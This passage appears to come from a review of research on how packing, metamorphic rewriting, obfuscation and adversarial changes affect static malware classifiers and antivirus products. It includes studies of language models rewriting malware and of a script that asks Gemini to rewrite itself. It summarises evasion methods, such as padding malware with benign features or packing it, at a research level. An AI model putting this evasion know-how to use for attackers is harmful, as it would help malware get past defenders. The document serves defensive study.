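The formula gives every opcode equal weight, so a rare one such as INT counts as much as MOV, usually the most common. The score might therefore have been detecting only a few unusual opcodes. To check, Runwal and colleagues deleted about 80% of the opcodes that occurred in the viruses but never in the benign programs. The 2012 scores weakened only slightly, and the viruses and benign programs remained separate.

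They then tested viruses that contained benign code, as Lin and Stamp's did. The table shows the 2012 errors after they added benign code equal to 30% of each virus's size.

| Detector | Threshold | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opcode graph | 0.5 | 4 | 6 |
| Hidden Markov model | −3.8 | 1 | 9 |

The Markov model had trained on viruses altered in the same way, so unfamiliar files alone do not explain its errors. Both detectors made ten errors, but the graph method faced a harder test. Runwal and colleagues compared each altered virus with the program that had supplied its added code, which made the two look as similar as possible. When they instead used a randomly chosen benign program, which they considered a fairer comparison, the graph method tolerated the added code better. This suggests that the graph score may be more robust than the Markov model.

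None of these altered viruses was a working program, because the researchers edited the opcode sequences without trying to produce files that would run. A real virus would have to keep working, and large amounts of dead code can themselves be a warning sign, so the error counts are close to the worst case for the defender. However, *Metamorphic Malware Detection Using Linear Discriminant Analysis and Graph Similarity* (2018) reports that other researchers later published a metamorphic worm that easily evades both the Markov detector and the graph detector.

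Like the earlier experiments by Wong and Govindaraj, the graph experiment by Runwal and colleagues relied on NGVCK. Wong used a version released in June 2001. The agreement among the three experiments shows that the NGVCK results are repeatable, but it provides little evidence about other engines. Runwal and colleagues called for a standard collection of metamorphic malware for comparing detectors.

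### Rewritten malware and newer classifiers

Studies from 2025 and 2026 use larger collections of malware and modern classifiers. They usually alter the malware with an openly available tool that rewrites some of a program's instructions. This limited rewriting has done little to reduce the classifiers' performance.

Brosolo, Vinod P. and Conti (2025), in *The Road Less Traveled*, trained a neural network that treats a file's bytes as a greyscale image and sorts malware into 15 families. Its F1 score was 87.8% on unaltered files, 84.7% on files rewritten by a tool that replaces individual instructions in the code section, and 35.7% on files packed with UPX. Applying the rewriting tool two or three times made no significant difference. They explain that replacing instructions hardly changes the image, whereas packing changes most of it. The three scores come from different sets of files, because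 the tool could rewrite 83% of the collection and UPX could pack only 25%, but this is unlikely to account for the gap of almost 50 points between rewritten and packed files.

In *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026) trained LightGBM on 2,381 EMBER features. It detected 99.77% of the malware in the ordinary test set and 99.80% of the malware rewritten with the same tool. Most rewritten files had feature vectors more than 99% similar to the originals.

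Giri and colleagues nevertheless conclude that metamorphic rewriting significantly degrades the classifier, which their figures don't support. The detection rate fell, to 94.77% and lower, only when they also added random noise to the extracted features, and the resulting features may not correspond to any possible program. They tested the raw-byte network MalConv only on files with randomly corrupted bytes, not on rewritten files. The rewriting experiment also contained no benign files, so its reported precision of 100% was guaranteed.

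More thorough rewriting can have a much larger effect. *AsmRAG* (Karbab, 2026) repeatedly compiled the source code of five malware families with different compilers and optimisation settings. This changes the instructions throughout a program while keeping its behaviour, though it isn't metamorphism because no virus rewrites itself. Each test withheld one optimisation level from the training data. The F1 score of a classifier using EMBER features was 93.2% on unoptimised programs and 76.4% on the most heavily optimised ones.

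If the test set contained only malware, as Karbab describes, precision is always 100% and the scores correspond to detection rates of about 87% and 62%. The F1 score of a network that works on images of the files also fell, from 92.0% to 79.2%. The sample was small, with five families and 30 compiled versions of each, or about 150 files in total. Karbab reports the variation over repeated training runs, which does not measure how much the results might change with five other families.

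These findings are compatible because EMBER features draw on the whole file, and replacing scattered instructions leaves most of it unchanged. A different compiler setting can also change section sizes, byte statistics and import order. A classifier that relies little on code will therefore resist rewriting that affects only code, whether or not it detects malicious behaviour.

Metamorphic test sets can still be very small. *SeqShield* (Ghodeshwar et al., 2026), a study of behaviour-based detection, rewrote each of 40 rootkits (malware that hides its presence on a computer) ten times. Of the 400 resulting files, 310 were used for training and 90 for testing. If the researchers kept all ten versions of each rootkit in the same set, the test files came from only nine originals. Otherwise, some test files were close relatives of training files.

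### Polymorphic engines

Researchers appear to have rarely tested modern byte and opcode classifiers on polymorphic engines. One likely reason is that antivirus products can detect polymorphic viruses by emulation, as *Metamorphism* notes, but detection by emulation does not show how a static classifier would perform.

The available evidence is indirect. Runwal and colleagues mention an earlier opcode-graph method by Anderson and colleagues that worked on polymorphic viruses, but that method used dynamic analysis. Aghakhani and colleagues' fully encrypted files from 2020 have unreadable bodies, like polymorphic malware, but they all contain the same unpacking routine.

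Some recent collections contain polymorphic malware. Brosolo and colleagues included 380 files of Parite, which they describe as a polymorphic virus, among their 15 families. Parite was also among the 17 families in Karbab's main experiment, which tested on newer files than it trained on. Karbab's system, which compares individual functions with a library of known code, identified Parite with an F1 score of 84.3%, the second-lowest of any family, compared with 95% overall. This doesn't show that polymorphism caused the difficulty, because the test included only 91 Parite files and Karbab attributes the errors to confusion with Muce, a family with nearly identical infection routines.

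Parite also infects existing programs, so an infected file can still contain the original program's readable code and headers. Naming the family of such a file is a different task from recognising a new decryption routine. A direct test of the second task would withhold a whole engine from training and include benign programs with similar encryption.

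## Experiments with obfuscation tools and with changes aimed at a classifier

Virus generators and most obfuscation tools follow the same rewriting rules regardless of which detector will scan the output. Researchers can measure a tool's effect by running it on many programs and retesting a classifier on the results. In a second kind of experiment, researchers choose changes to make a particular classifier mislabel the file. An input altered this way is called an adversarial example.

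The two designs measure different things. Let f be the classifier, x a malicious file and T a change that keeps the file's behaviour the same. The miss rates are then

untargeted: the share of files x with f(T(x)) = benign, for one T fixed in advance

targeted: the share of files x with f(T(x)) = benign, for at least one T in a permitted set

If the permitted set includes the fixed change, the targeted rate can't be lower than the untargeted one.

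An untargeted test estimates how well a classifier will cope with malware authors who use a common tool to slow down analysts or defeat signatures. The estimate is less reliable the more the tools in the test differ from those in use. A targeted test shows what an attacker with a given level of knowledge could achieve. The attack's success rate doesn't predict how much malware in circulation will evade the classifier, because many malware authors may never make the effort. A failed attack doesn't prove that a classifier is safe, since a better attack might succeed by searching a larger set of changes.

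The attacker's knowledge therefore matters greatly. Park and Yener (2020), in *A survey on practical adversarial examples for malware classifiers*, distinguish white-box attackers, who know the whole model and its training data, from black-box attackers, who see only its inputs and outputs. Grey-box covers everything in between, so a study that uses the term has to define it. Park and Yener also warn that many attacks produce only an altered list of features. Turning that list back into a program is difficult, and the program may not work or may behave differently from the original.

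### Obfuscated Android apps

Android apps consist mostly of Dalvik bytecode, which is written for a virtual machine rather than a physical processor. Standard tools convert this bytecode to readable text, so researchers can extract opcode sequences from an app much as they do from a Windows program.

Bacci, Bartoli and colleagues trained a support vector machine on opcode 3-grams from 3,500 benign and 3,500 malicious apps in *Impact of Code Obfuscation on Android Malware Detection* (2018). They then applied eight obfuscation techniques together to every malicious app. Some of these techniques, such as renaming, leave opcodes mostly unchanged, while others reorder instructions or add junk code. The false negative rate rose from 2.6% on the original malware to 89.8% on the obfuscated copies. Those copies included altered versions of apps from the training set, so the classifier failed even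 on programs whose original versions it had been trained on.

The obfuscation had little effect on a second classifier, which used the requests each app made to the operating system while running. Its false negative rate in 2018 rose from 5.8% to 7.5%. However, it flagged 9.9% of benign apps, compared with 3.7% for the opcode classifier.

Bacci and colleagues then retrained both classifiers with obfuscated apps as half of the malicious examples. The opcode classifier now missed 0.1% of the obfuscated malware, but its false positive rate rose to 6.6%. They concluded in 2018 that opcode n-grams can capture what makes an obfuscated app malicious if the training data includes obfuscated malware.

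Aghakhani and colleagues objected that none of the benign training apps were obfuscated, so the classifier might have learned to detect obfuscation. The 2018 error rates fit that explanation. After retraining, the classifier missed 0.6% of the ordinary malware but only 0.1% of the obfuscated malware, which should have been harder to recognise if the classifier was detecting malicious code. The false positive rate of 6.6% doesn't test this explanation, because it was also measured on benign apps without obfuscation. A test on obfuscated benign apps would have shown whether the classifier flagged them all.

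In *Unraveling the Key of Machine Learning-based Android Malware Detection*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) obfuscated their whole test set, not just the malware. They rebuilt 12 published detectors, trained them on the same unobfuscated apps and retested them on 1,303 apps after each of four kinds of obfuscation. The table gives the 2024 F1 scores for seven of the detectors. Reflection, in the last column, means calling functions indirectly by name.

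| Detector | Main evidence | Original apps | Renamed identifiers | Encrypted resources | Modified code | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McLaughlin et al. | Opcode sequence | 0.750 | 0.699 | 0.722 | 0.175 | 0.727 |
| DeepRefiner | Bytecode | 0.692 | 0.618 | 0.658 | 0.297 | 0.612 |
| MamaDroid | Code structure | 0.653 | 0.274 | 0.449 | 0.150 | 0.461 |
| MSDroid | Code structure | 0.672 | 0.675 | 0.610 | 0.356 | 0.494 |
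| Kim et al. | Mixed, including opcodes | 0.795 | 0.795 | 0.611 | 0.795 | 0.798 |
| Drebin | Mixed, without opcodes | 0.732 | 0.702 | 0.701 | 0.732 | 0.732 |
| Xmal | Selected functions and permissions | 0.727 | 0.727 | 0.727 | 0.727 | 0.727 |

Modified code did the most damage to the detectors that depend on the order or structure of instructions. The opcode network scored only 0.175. Calling every app malicious would have scored about 0.18 if one in ten of the obfuscated apps was malicious, as in the full dataset.

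The detector by Kim et al. also uses opcodes, but modified code had no effect on it. When Liu and colleagues removed its opcode features in a separate 2024 test, its F1 score fell only from 0.726 to 0.724, so it had hardly been using them. The detector was instead vulnerable to encrypted resources.

Xmal's score stayed the same because it checks for a hand-picked list of functions, most of which belong to Android itself, and the obfuscation tools did not alter those. But a detector can be robust without being accurate. RAMDA, another detector of this type, scored 0.635 in all five conditions in 2024, and only one of the other 11 detectors scored lower on the original apps.

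*A Large-Scale Empirical Study on the Effects of Code Obfuscations* (Hammad, Garcia and Malek, 2018) reported that the average detection rate of leading commercial Android anti-malware products fell from 87% on original apps to 67% on a set of 73,362 obfuscated apps.

### Windows programs changed without knowledge of the classifier

The closest Windows equivalent to the Android tests is Karbab's experiment with compiler settings, in which heavier optimisation weakened a classifier that used EMBER features. For raw bytes, the fullest comparison is still *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge* (2018), in which Fleshman, Raff and colleagues tested a byte n-gram model and MalConv, both trained on about two million files, alongside four commercial antivirus products that they were not allowed to name.

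In their first test, in 2018, Fleshman and colleagues made up to ten random edits to each of 1,000 malicious files, stopping if the file evaded the detector. The attacker knew nothing about the detectors. Three files evaded the n-gram model and 20 evaded MalConv, while between 130 and 783 evaded each antivirus product. The files that evaded the learned models had been close to the detection threshold before any edits. The researchers used types of edit meant to keep the files working, but did not run each file to check.

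Part of the learned models' advantage may come from their low detection thresholds. In 2018 the n-gram model flagged 7.9% of benign files and MalConv 9.3%, far more than would be acceptable in an antivirus product. A malicious file's score therefore had to fall a long way before either model classified it as benign. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because the product that the most files evaded also flagged 5.7% of benign files.

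Signatures are probably the larger part, since one edit can break a signature, whereas the learned models used evidence from throughout the file.

In 2018, Fleshman and colleagues packed the test files with UPX. MalConv's false positive rate rose from 9.3% to 31.9% and its false negative rate from 2.8% to 7.8%, and the n-gram model showed the same pattern. Three of the four products missed more malware, but their false positive rates barely changed. One of the three had its false negative rate rise from 0.5% to 39.2%. The fourth product became slightly better at detecting malware, probably because it could unpack UPX files.

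The learned models did much worse when the researchers added a small malicious routine to benign programs. In this 2018 test, the n-gram model flagged 14.9% of 13,560 programs before they were infected and 15.3% afterward. MalConv's rate rose by 1.2 percentage points. One antivirus product's rate rose by 22.1 points, and the other three each detected less than 1.5% of the infected files.

The infection did leave evidence in the file. A new n-gram model, trained to separate infected programs from others, was 97.6% accurate in 2018. The original models had missed the infections because their training data contained too few similar examples. But Fleshman and colleagues point out that training on one infection tool's output may only teach a model to recognise that tool.

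### Language models as rewriting tools

A language model can rewrite a program without hand-written rules. In *Can LLMs Obfuscate Code?*, Mohseni, Mohammadi and colleagues (2024) tested this on assembly code. They built a dataset of 328,200 samples from 20-line snippets and asked several models to add dead code, swap registers or reorder instructions. Three malware analysts ranked the results for 200 snippets and placed GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeekCoder-v2 highest. Llama 3.1 sometimes produced no valid assembly.

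The experiment did not establish whether the rewritten code still worked. Mohseni and colleagues considered it impossible to check that many pieces of code for equivalence, so they measured how far the entropy of the text had changed and how similar the two versions were. High similarity doesn't show that two versions behave the same way, since one wrong register can break a program. In 2024, a small model called CodeT5 got similarity scores of up to 0.99, largely by copying its input. The researchers also did not test any malware classifier, so the study shows that models could produce plausible variations but not how those variations affect detection.

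*LLMalMorph* (Akil and colleagues, 2025) tested classifiers on variants of ten Windows malware samples. A language model produced 618 of them by rewriting the samples' source code function by function. The model had no information about the classifiers, but an attacker using this method needs the malware's source code, and a researcher had to fix errors in some variants by hand before they would compile.

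With thresholds set for a false positive rate of 0.1%, MalConv and an image-based network detected none of the ten original samples, so the variants had no detection to evade. This is one of the few recent results for a raw-byte network, but ten files are far too few to estimate a detection rate. By comparison, MalConv's resistance to edits in 2018 was measured with a much looser threshold.

A third classifier, MalGraph, which analyses the structure of a program's code, detected four of the ten. The share of variants that evaded it depended heavily on the sample and the kind of rewriting. The share reached 91% for one combination but was zero for 15 of the 24.

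Many variants also behaved differently from the original. Akil and colleagues ran the variants that fewer antivirus engines detected and compared the Windows functions they called, in order, with those the original called. Depending on the sample, between 20% and 86% of these variants kept the original sequence nearly intact, with 30% doing so for the sample that had the 91% evasion rate. The evasion rates therefore probably include many programs that no longer did what the original did.

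Newer models are better at keeping the code working. In *The Infinite Mutation Engine?* (2026), Hortea, Varlese and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write a data-theft program many times in Lua, a scripting language, and kept only the versions that passed automatic tests. Each working version cost less than a dollar. When the researchers asked for code unlike the earlier versions, a clustering algorithm left at least 88% of the versions ungrouped for three of the program's four parts.

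Even so, a single static signature matched every version, because it looked for the connections between the parts, which had stayed the same. But the signature is specific to one program design, and a different design would need another. The experiment also used scripts, which contain no machine code, so it doesn't show how an opcode classifier or a raw-byte network would perform on compiled malware.

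Defenders can use the same ability to produce varied training data, as *Defending FCG-Based Malware Detectors Against Metamorphic Android Variants via LLM-Powered Code Refactoring* (2026) proposes for Android.

### Changes chosen to mislead a classifier

Aghakhani and colleagues carried out a targeted attack in their 2020 study of packing. They first trained a random forest on 7,912 malicious files and equal numbers of packed and unpacked benign files, in which particular packers were not associated with malware. On ordinary test files, it had a false positive rate of 9.70% and a false negative rate of 5.33%.

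In this 2020 experiment, the researchers then took all 2,494 malicious test files that the forest had detected and added byte patterns and strings that were more common in benign programs. The forest labelled 2,483 of the altered files (99.6%) benign. With more additions, it labelled 1,966 of them (79%) benign with a confidence above 0.9. The changes affected an average of about 34 features for the first result and 70 for the second, out of more than 56,000.

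The attacker in this experiment knew which features the classifier used and how common they were in benign files, so this was at least a grey-box attack. The researchers used a sandbox, an isolated environment for running suspicious files, to check that the additions had not changed the malware's behaviour. A group of researchers reported a similar bypass of a commercial product in 2019.

When the 2020 forest classified a packed file correctly, its average confidence was 0.89. Its confidence was higher than that for most of the altered malware, so if defenders sent only low-confidence results to a human analyst, the analyst would never see those files.

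In *Can you See me?*, Soi, Maiorca and colleagues (2023) tested both obfuscation and changes aimed at the classifier on one model, so their effects can be separated. The model was the opcode network by McLaughlin et al. that also appears in the table of Android detectors. They altered about 1,000 malicious apps. The targeted changes assumed a grey-box attacker who knew how the network extracted and encoded opcodes.

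| Change to the apps (2023) | Detection rate | Chosen against the network? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | – |
| Instructions that do nothing | 45% | No |
| Selected opcodes behind a condition | 38% | Yes |
| Selected opcodes | 24% | Yes |

The untargeted change alone accounts for 48 of the 69 percentage points lost in the worst case, so a malware author with no knowledge of this network could have caused most of the drop in detection. One passage in the study gives a detection rate of 93% after the untargeted change, the same as for the original apps. This is probably an error, since the passage's other figures also match those for the original apps, and the study's summary agrees with the 45%.

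To check that the altered apps still worked, Soi and colleagues ran about 30% of them in an emulator for one minute each, which may be too short to reveal every fault. They also proposed a score for how easily a human analyst would notice each change, and the plain do-nothing instructions were the most conspicuous. They know of no ordinary Android app that contains such instructions, so a defender could look for them or remove them before classification.

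Some attacks on learned models fail. In 2018, Fleshman and colleagues used the n-gram model's scores to find an important region in each of 40,000 malicious files and overwrote it. The region averaged under 0.5% of the file. Only 0.13% of the files then evaded the n-gram model, and MalConv's accuracy hardly changed, even when the replacement bytes came from benign training files. The researchers accepted that overwriting could break a program, so the 0.13% rate, if anything, overstates the attack's success.

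Two things may explain why this result differs from that of the 2020 attack, which also used benign content. Aghakhani and colleagues chose features that occurred often in benign programs, whereas a random piece of a benign file may contain nothing that strongly affects the model's classification. They also added content in as many places as they needed, while the overwriting test changed one small region.

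### How benign content can outweigh malicious content

If a classifier treats some features as evidence that a file is harmless, an attacker can exploit this by adding those features to malware. For example, a linear model computes a weighted sum of a file's features and classifies the file as malicious if the sum is above zero. If a malicious file scores 5 and an attacker adds 34 features that each have a weight of −0.2, the score falls by 6.8 to −1.8. The model then classifies the file as benign, even though all its malicious features are still there. If the model converts scores to probabilities with the usual logistic formula, the estimated probability that the file is malicious falls from 99% to 14%.

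The model counts benign features as evidence that a file is harmless, whereas a human analyst would call a program that steals passwords malicious however much harmless material came with it. The model's rule works on ordinary files because, in the training data, programs with many benign features usually are benign. An attacker can break that link by adding benign content that never runs. Removing malicious features is harder, because the program may need them.

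Random forests don't add up weights, but an attacker can change their vote in much the same way, by adding benign features that some of the trees check for. Aghakhani and colleagues add that packing makes the problem worse, because an attacker can change features that don't affect the program's behaviour. They expected a classifier using features from dynamic analysis to require a more complex attack.

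If a model's features could only raise a file's malware score, adding content to the file would not help it evade detection. However, the model could not use features that indicate legitimate software, which could mean more false alarms.

### Success against one model and failure against another

An altered file evades a model by changing the evidence the model uses, which may differ from one model to another. The 2018 test of random edits followed an earlier experiment by Anderson and colleagues, whose classifier used header fields and statistics about strings and bytes. Random edits of the same general kind evaded that classifier 13% of the time, and choosing the edits with a learning algorithm raised this only to 16%. Fleshman and colleagues found evasion rates of 0.3% for the n-gram model and 2% for MalConv.

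In a 2025 study, Akil and colleagues compared their own variants with those made by an existing attack program, which searches for changes that let malware evade MalGraph. The program succeeded on three of the four samples that MalGraph had detected. They then submitted the resulting files to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with dozens of antivirus engines. One successful variant, made from the ransomware Babuk, had evaded MalGraph completely, but 72.7% of the engines detected it, slightly more than the 71.8% that detected the original.

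An attack designed against one detector sometimes works against others. In 2018, Fleshman and colleagues used only the n-gram model to choose which regions of a file to overwrite, yet overwriting them reduced the antivirus products' detection rates more than overwriting random regions did. The products and the model evidently relied on some of the same parts of a file. The changes hardly affected the n-gram model itself, probably because the rest of the file contained enough evidence.

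There is little recent evidence on this question for raw-byte networks. Hortea and colleagues cite a system by Li et al. that combines a language model with trial-and-error learning to produce Windows malware that bypasses MalConv. The same malware might not get past a newer network such as MalwareFormer, or a product that combines a raw-byte network with signatures and dynamic analysis.

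## Observations of antivirus products and of malware in circulation

The practical effect of a classifier's errors on packed files depends on how many of the files it scans are packed. In the security company's data for 2015 to 2018, about 75% of malicious programs and up to 50% of benign ones were packed, and Aghakhani and colleagues treat these figures as lower limits. They also cite a study by Rahbarinia, Balduzzi and Perdisci of three million software downloads over seven months of 2014, in which 58% of malicious files and 54% of benign ones used a known packer. More than half of the 69 packers appeared in both kinds of file, although a few, such as NSPack, appeared only in malware.

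### Why newer figures disagree

Newer estimates of the share of Windows malware that is packed range from about 20% to 76%, largely because researchers count packing differently. *ViPER* reports 76.20% for malware and 73.08% for benign files, counting every file in which the tool Detect It Easy found a known packer, protector or installer. *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Windows Malware Classification* (Dambra, Han and colleagues, 2023) used the same tool with additional signatures but left installers out of its collection. It found packing in 22% of 67,000 malicious files from 2021 and 2022.

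Estimates of how much malware is packed depend on the detection tool, even when the files are identical. *Family Ties*, by Vitale, van Liebergen and colleagues, examined 79,993 malicious programs, most of them from Dambra and colleagues' collection. Detect It Easy found a known packer in 20.6% of them, while a set of detection rules for just 20 packers found one in 32.4%.

Both of those methods look for signatures, which private packers usually lack. Aghakhani and colleagues applied several detection methods to 41,794 malicious and 26,625 benign files from 2017, and their published counts give these shares:

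| Detection method | Malicious files identified as packed | Benign files identified as packed |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Packer Inspector, which runs the file | 67.0% | 22.7% |
| Security company's sandbox, which runs the file | 63.9% | 39.3% |
| Exeinfo PE signatures | 13.8% | 4.1% |
| YARA signatures | 9.3% | 5.7% |
| PEiD and F-Prot signatures | 6.3% | 4.5% |

The methods that run the file found several times as much packing as the signatures did, so Dambra and colleagues' 22%, which they call a lower bound, is compatible with a true share of more than half. Of the 34,044 files from 2017 that Deep Packer Inspector identified as packed, 89% used a Type III packer and only five used the most complicated types, V and VI.

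*MALET & Katalina* (2026) reports packing in only 610 malicious macOS files, or 1.36% of its malware, and UPX was the packer it found consistently. The search relied on static analysis, so it may have missed custom packers. In this dataset, UPX appeared only in malware, which makes it a useful warning sign unless legitimate macOS developers start using it.

### Antivirus engines on VirusTotal

Researchers have known since at least 2013 that antivirus products flag harmless packed programs. That year, Lakshman Nataraj packed 16,663 Windows system programs with four packers and uploaded them to VirusTotal. For three of the packers, at least ten antivirus engines flagged 96.7% of the files.

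Aghakhani and colleagues ran a similar test for their 2020 study with Themida, a commercial packer that legitimate software companies use. They packed 613 programs from a fresh installation of Windows 10, and more than ten engines flagged 564 of them. They also looked separately at six engines that, according to their makers, use machine learning on static features only. At least five of the six flagged 553 of the programs, or 90%.

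In February 2019, they tested the same six engines on a larger set, with 6,000 benign and 6,000 malicious files for each of ten packing tools. The table shows the range of each engine's results across the ten tools, with balanced accuracy calculated from the published error rates.

| Engine (February 2019) | False positive rate | False negative rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AV1 | 78.4–82.3% | 18.3–22.4% | 49.4–50.3% |
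| AV2 | 67.5–72.8% | 28.3–31.3% | 49.4–50.9% |
| AV3 | 74.5–82.0% | 19.1–25.5% | 49.1–50.2% |
| AV4 | 82.8–88.4% | 12.1–17.4% | 49.4–50.5% |
| AV5 | 67.3–90.0% | 9.4–33.9% | 49.3–50.5% |
| AV6 | 84.8–91.6% | 8.8–14.7% | 49.7–50.5% |

The engines caught most of the packed malware, but they flagged benign files just as often. With Themida, for example, AV1 flagged 79.2% of the benign files and 78.4% of the malicious ones. All 60 combinations of engine and packing tool performed about as well as random guessing. Aghakhani and colleagues conclude that the engines detect packing instead of maliciousness.

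That explains the false alarms, but not why the two rates match so closely. The engines left between 8% and 33% of the benign files unflagged, so something other than packing must have affected their decisions. File size and leftover installer data differed between malicious and benign programs in this collection, and both survive most packers. An engine that used such evidence should have flagged the two classes at least at slightly different rates. A mistake in matching scan results to files would also produce equal rates, so the comparison between benign and malicious files is somewhat uncertain. The test with Windows system programs doesn't have this problem, because every file in it was benign.

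### Why an installed product may behave differently

VirusTotal discourages using its results to compare antivirus products, as Aghakhani and colleagues acknowledge. Some of its engines are command-line versions that lack the installed product's behaviour monitoring. A vendor can also choose more sensitive settings for VirusTotal than for its customers, who would have to deal with the false alarms.

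An installed product may also check whether a file has a valid signature and how many other customers have it. Those checks can clear a well-known commercial program even if its packer looks suspicious. The files in the 2019 test would have failed both checks because the researchers had just repacked them. The test's false positive rates therefore apply to unfamiliar packed files and probably overstate how often customers see false alarms on ordinary packed software. In the 2018 test by Fleshman and colleagues, packing files with UPX barely changed the false positive rates of three commercial products.

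In July 2019, researchers reported that they could get almost any known malware past the machine-learning engine of the antivirus company Cylance by adding harmless content from a video game to the file. Games often use the same protective techniques as malware, so Cylance had to choose between flagging many games and trusting files that resembled games.

### How mistaken labels enter training data

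False positives on VirusTotal also affect classifiers unconnected to the engines, because many researchers use its results to label their training files. Joyce and colleagues labelled the EMBER2024 files this way. They called a file malicious if at least five products without known business ties to each other detected it, and benign if no product detected it in a scan at least 30 days after it first appeared. They discarded the files in between.

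At least five of the six learning-based engines flagged 90% of the Windows programs packed with Themida. A rule that labels any program with at least five detections as malware would have added those programs to a training set as malware.

Suppose researchers collect 1,000 benign programs, half of them packed, and label a program malicious if five or more antivirus engines flag it. If at least five engines flag 90% of the packed programs and none flags any of the others, the researchers will mislabel 450 packed programs as malicious. Only 50 of the 550 programs still labeled benign are packed, so the packed share of the benign class falls from 50% to 9%. A classifier trained on these labels will learn to associate packing with malware, even though half of the benign programs collected were packed.

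If the test files are labelled the same way, the test counts a false alarm on one of the 450 mislabelled programs as a correct detection, so the classifier's measured error rate stays low. Aghakhani and colleagues describe an endless loop in which researchers train new detectors on polluted datasets and use those detectors to label more data.

The example is deliberately extreme, since engines have often seen popular legitimate programs before. Waiting 30 days or more also gives vendors time to correct mistakes. But strict rules also introduce bias. If packed benign programs often get between one and four detections, discarding those files removes some of the examples a classifier most needs. Malware that still has no detections after the wait ends up in the benign class.

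### Packed malware in a commercial feed

Dambra and colleagues found no sign that packing made malware harder to classify. They collected 100 malicious files from each of 670 families in VirusTotal's feed. Their 16,611 benign programs came from a clean Windows 10 computer where they had installed the packages from Chocolatey, a community-maintained software catalogue. They excluded benign files with more than three detections on VirusTotal.

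The study used about 30,400 static features, mostly following Aghakhani and colleagues' method, and did not unpack any files. Byte n-grams made up 13,000 of the features, strings 10,402, imported functions 3,732 and opcode n-grams 2,500. The rest described headers, sections, imported libraries, file size and entropy. In 2023, a random forest trained on these features detected 95.7% of the malware, and 95.6% of its alarms were correct. A second forest, which classified malware into 670 families, had an average F1 score of 84.8%.

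To measure the effect of packing, the researchers compared the share of packed files in each family with the forests' accuracy on that family. The correlation was 0.015 for detection and 0.0001 for naming the family in 2023. With 670 families, the detection figure is compatible with a true correlation between about −0.06 and 0.09, so any linear relationship is weak.

The families that the static detector missed most often in 2023 were mainly unwanted software and viruses that infect other programs. In eight of the ten hardest families to detect, at most 10% of the files were packed. Among files infected with the Pioneer virus, 6% were packed, and the detector caught only 40%. Dambra and colleagues explain that such viruses usually attach their code to benign programs, so the infected files vary widely and resemble harmless software.

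They attribute the good results on packed files to common packers leaving parts of a file untouched, so that byte sequences from those parts work like signatures. Some packers also encrypt so weakly that a distinctive sequence in the original program becomes an equally distinctive sequence in the packed one. The 2023 importance scores are consistent with this explanation. Byte n-grams contributed 49% of the detector's total feature importance on unpacked files and 62% on packed ones, while opcode n-grams' share fell from 23% to 8%.

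Vitale and colleagues grouped their files with SSDeep and TLSH, two tools that measure how similar whole files are. In 22% to 23% of the groups that wrongly mixed several families, every file showed signs of the same packer. Packing therefore caused problems for at least one kind of static analysis on largely the same malware. Unlike these fixed similarity measures, a trained classifier can learn to discount bytes that many families share.

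### Reconciling the field results with the laboratory

Dambra and colleagues trained their classifiers on files from most of the packers that appeared in the test data. UPX alone accounted for nearly two-thirds of the packed files, and random splits put files from the same packers and families in both the training and the test data. The withheld-packer tests instead kept the packers used for testing out of the training data.

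The two studies also measured different errors. When Aghakhani and colleagues (2020) withheld a packer from the training data, their random forest still caught more than 95% of the malware but often flagged benign files. Dambra and colleagues' comparison by family includes no benign files, so it cannot measure false alarms on packed legitimate software.

Custom packers may have weakened the measured correlation further. Dambra and colleagues identified packers by their signatures, so they would have counted a family with an unknown private packer as unpacked. They acknowledge that some of the hardest families may use such packers. Custom packers probably contributed to the much worse result in 2020, when a classifier that Aghakhani and colleagues trained on files from well-known packers missed about 42% of packed malware from circulation.

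Dambra and colleagues tested their detectors on new malware, though they did not separate the effect of new packers from that of new families. On 18,000 files from about 1,500 families absent from the training data, the static detector caught 81.5% in 2023. A detector that used dynamic analysis caught 89.8% of the same files, although it had performed worse than the static one on families seen in training. One would expect this advantage if static features work partly as signatures of known malware, whether or not the new files were packed.

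### Malware that products initially missed

EMBER2024 contains a more recent test of unfamiliar malware. Joyce and colleagues collected files between September 2023 and December 2024, trained a LightGBM classifier on those from the first 52 weeks and tested it on those from the last 12. At a false positive rate of 1%, the classifier detected 94.48% of the malware.

Joyce and colleagues also set aside 6,315 malicious files that none of the roughly 70 products on VirusTotal detected at first but at least five detected in a later scan. They combined these files with the 303,000 benign test files and measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the average precision as the alarm threshold falls and the classifier catches more malware. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing scores about the proportion of files that are malicious.

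| Malicious files in the test | Number | Malicious share | Area under the precision–recall curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test malware | 303,000 | 50% | 0.997 |
| New families | 2,709 | 0.9% | 0.899 |
| Initially undetected malware | 6,315 | 2.0% | 0.572 |

The first score is not directly comparable with the other two, because precision is easier to achieve when half the files are malicious. Random guessing would score slightly higher on the initially undetected files than on the new families, but LightGBM scored much lower on them. Time doesn't explain this difference, because the undetected files came from all 64 weeks, including the year that the training data covered.

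On the same files, the ordinary AUC was still 0.954, which means about 13,900 benign files scored higher than a typical undetected malicious file. An antivirus product with a threshold low enough to catch that file would also raise thousands of false alarms.

The files are difficult partly because Joyce and colleagues chose ones that had evaded antivirus products that often use static machine learning themselves. The results cannot show how much of the difficulty comes from packing or rewriting, because the researchers did not compare results for packed and unpacked files. They tagged a file with a packer only when a name that an antivirus product gave the file mentioned one, and about 99,000 files in the whole collection have such a tag. The set also includes Android apps, Linux programs and PDF documents. Among Windows programs, classifiers trained for a single file type scored 0.854 on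 .NET files, 0.665 on 32-bit programs and 0.465 on 64-bit programs.

### Malware that uses language models to rewrite itself

In 2025, malware authors began experimenting with programs that request new code from a language model while running. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes PROMPTFLUX, a malicious script that Google identified in June 2025. It prompts Gemini, Google's language model, for code to help it evade antivirus software. One version prompts Gemini to rewrite the entire script every hour.

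Google's analysts considered PROMPTFLUX experimental. In some samples the author had disabled the function that replaces the script with its new version, and the malware could not yet compromise a victim's computer or network. Google shut down the accounts and other resources behind it. Each hourly rewrite had to keep the access key for Gemini, the decoy program and the instructions for the next rewrite. These constant parts could give a static detector something to recognise, as the connections between components did in Hortea and colleagues' experiment with rewritten scripts.

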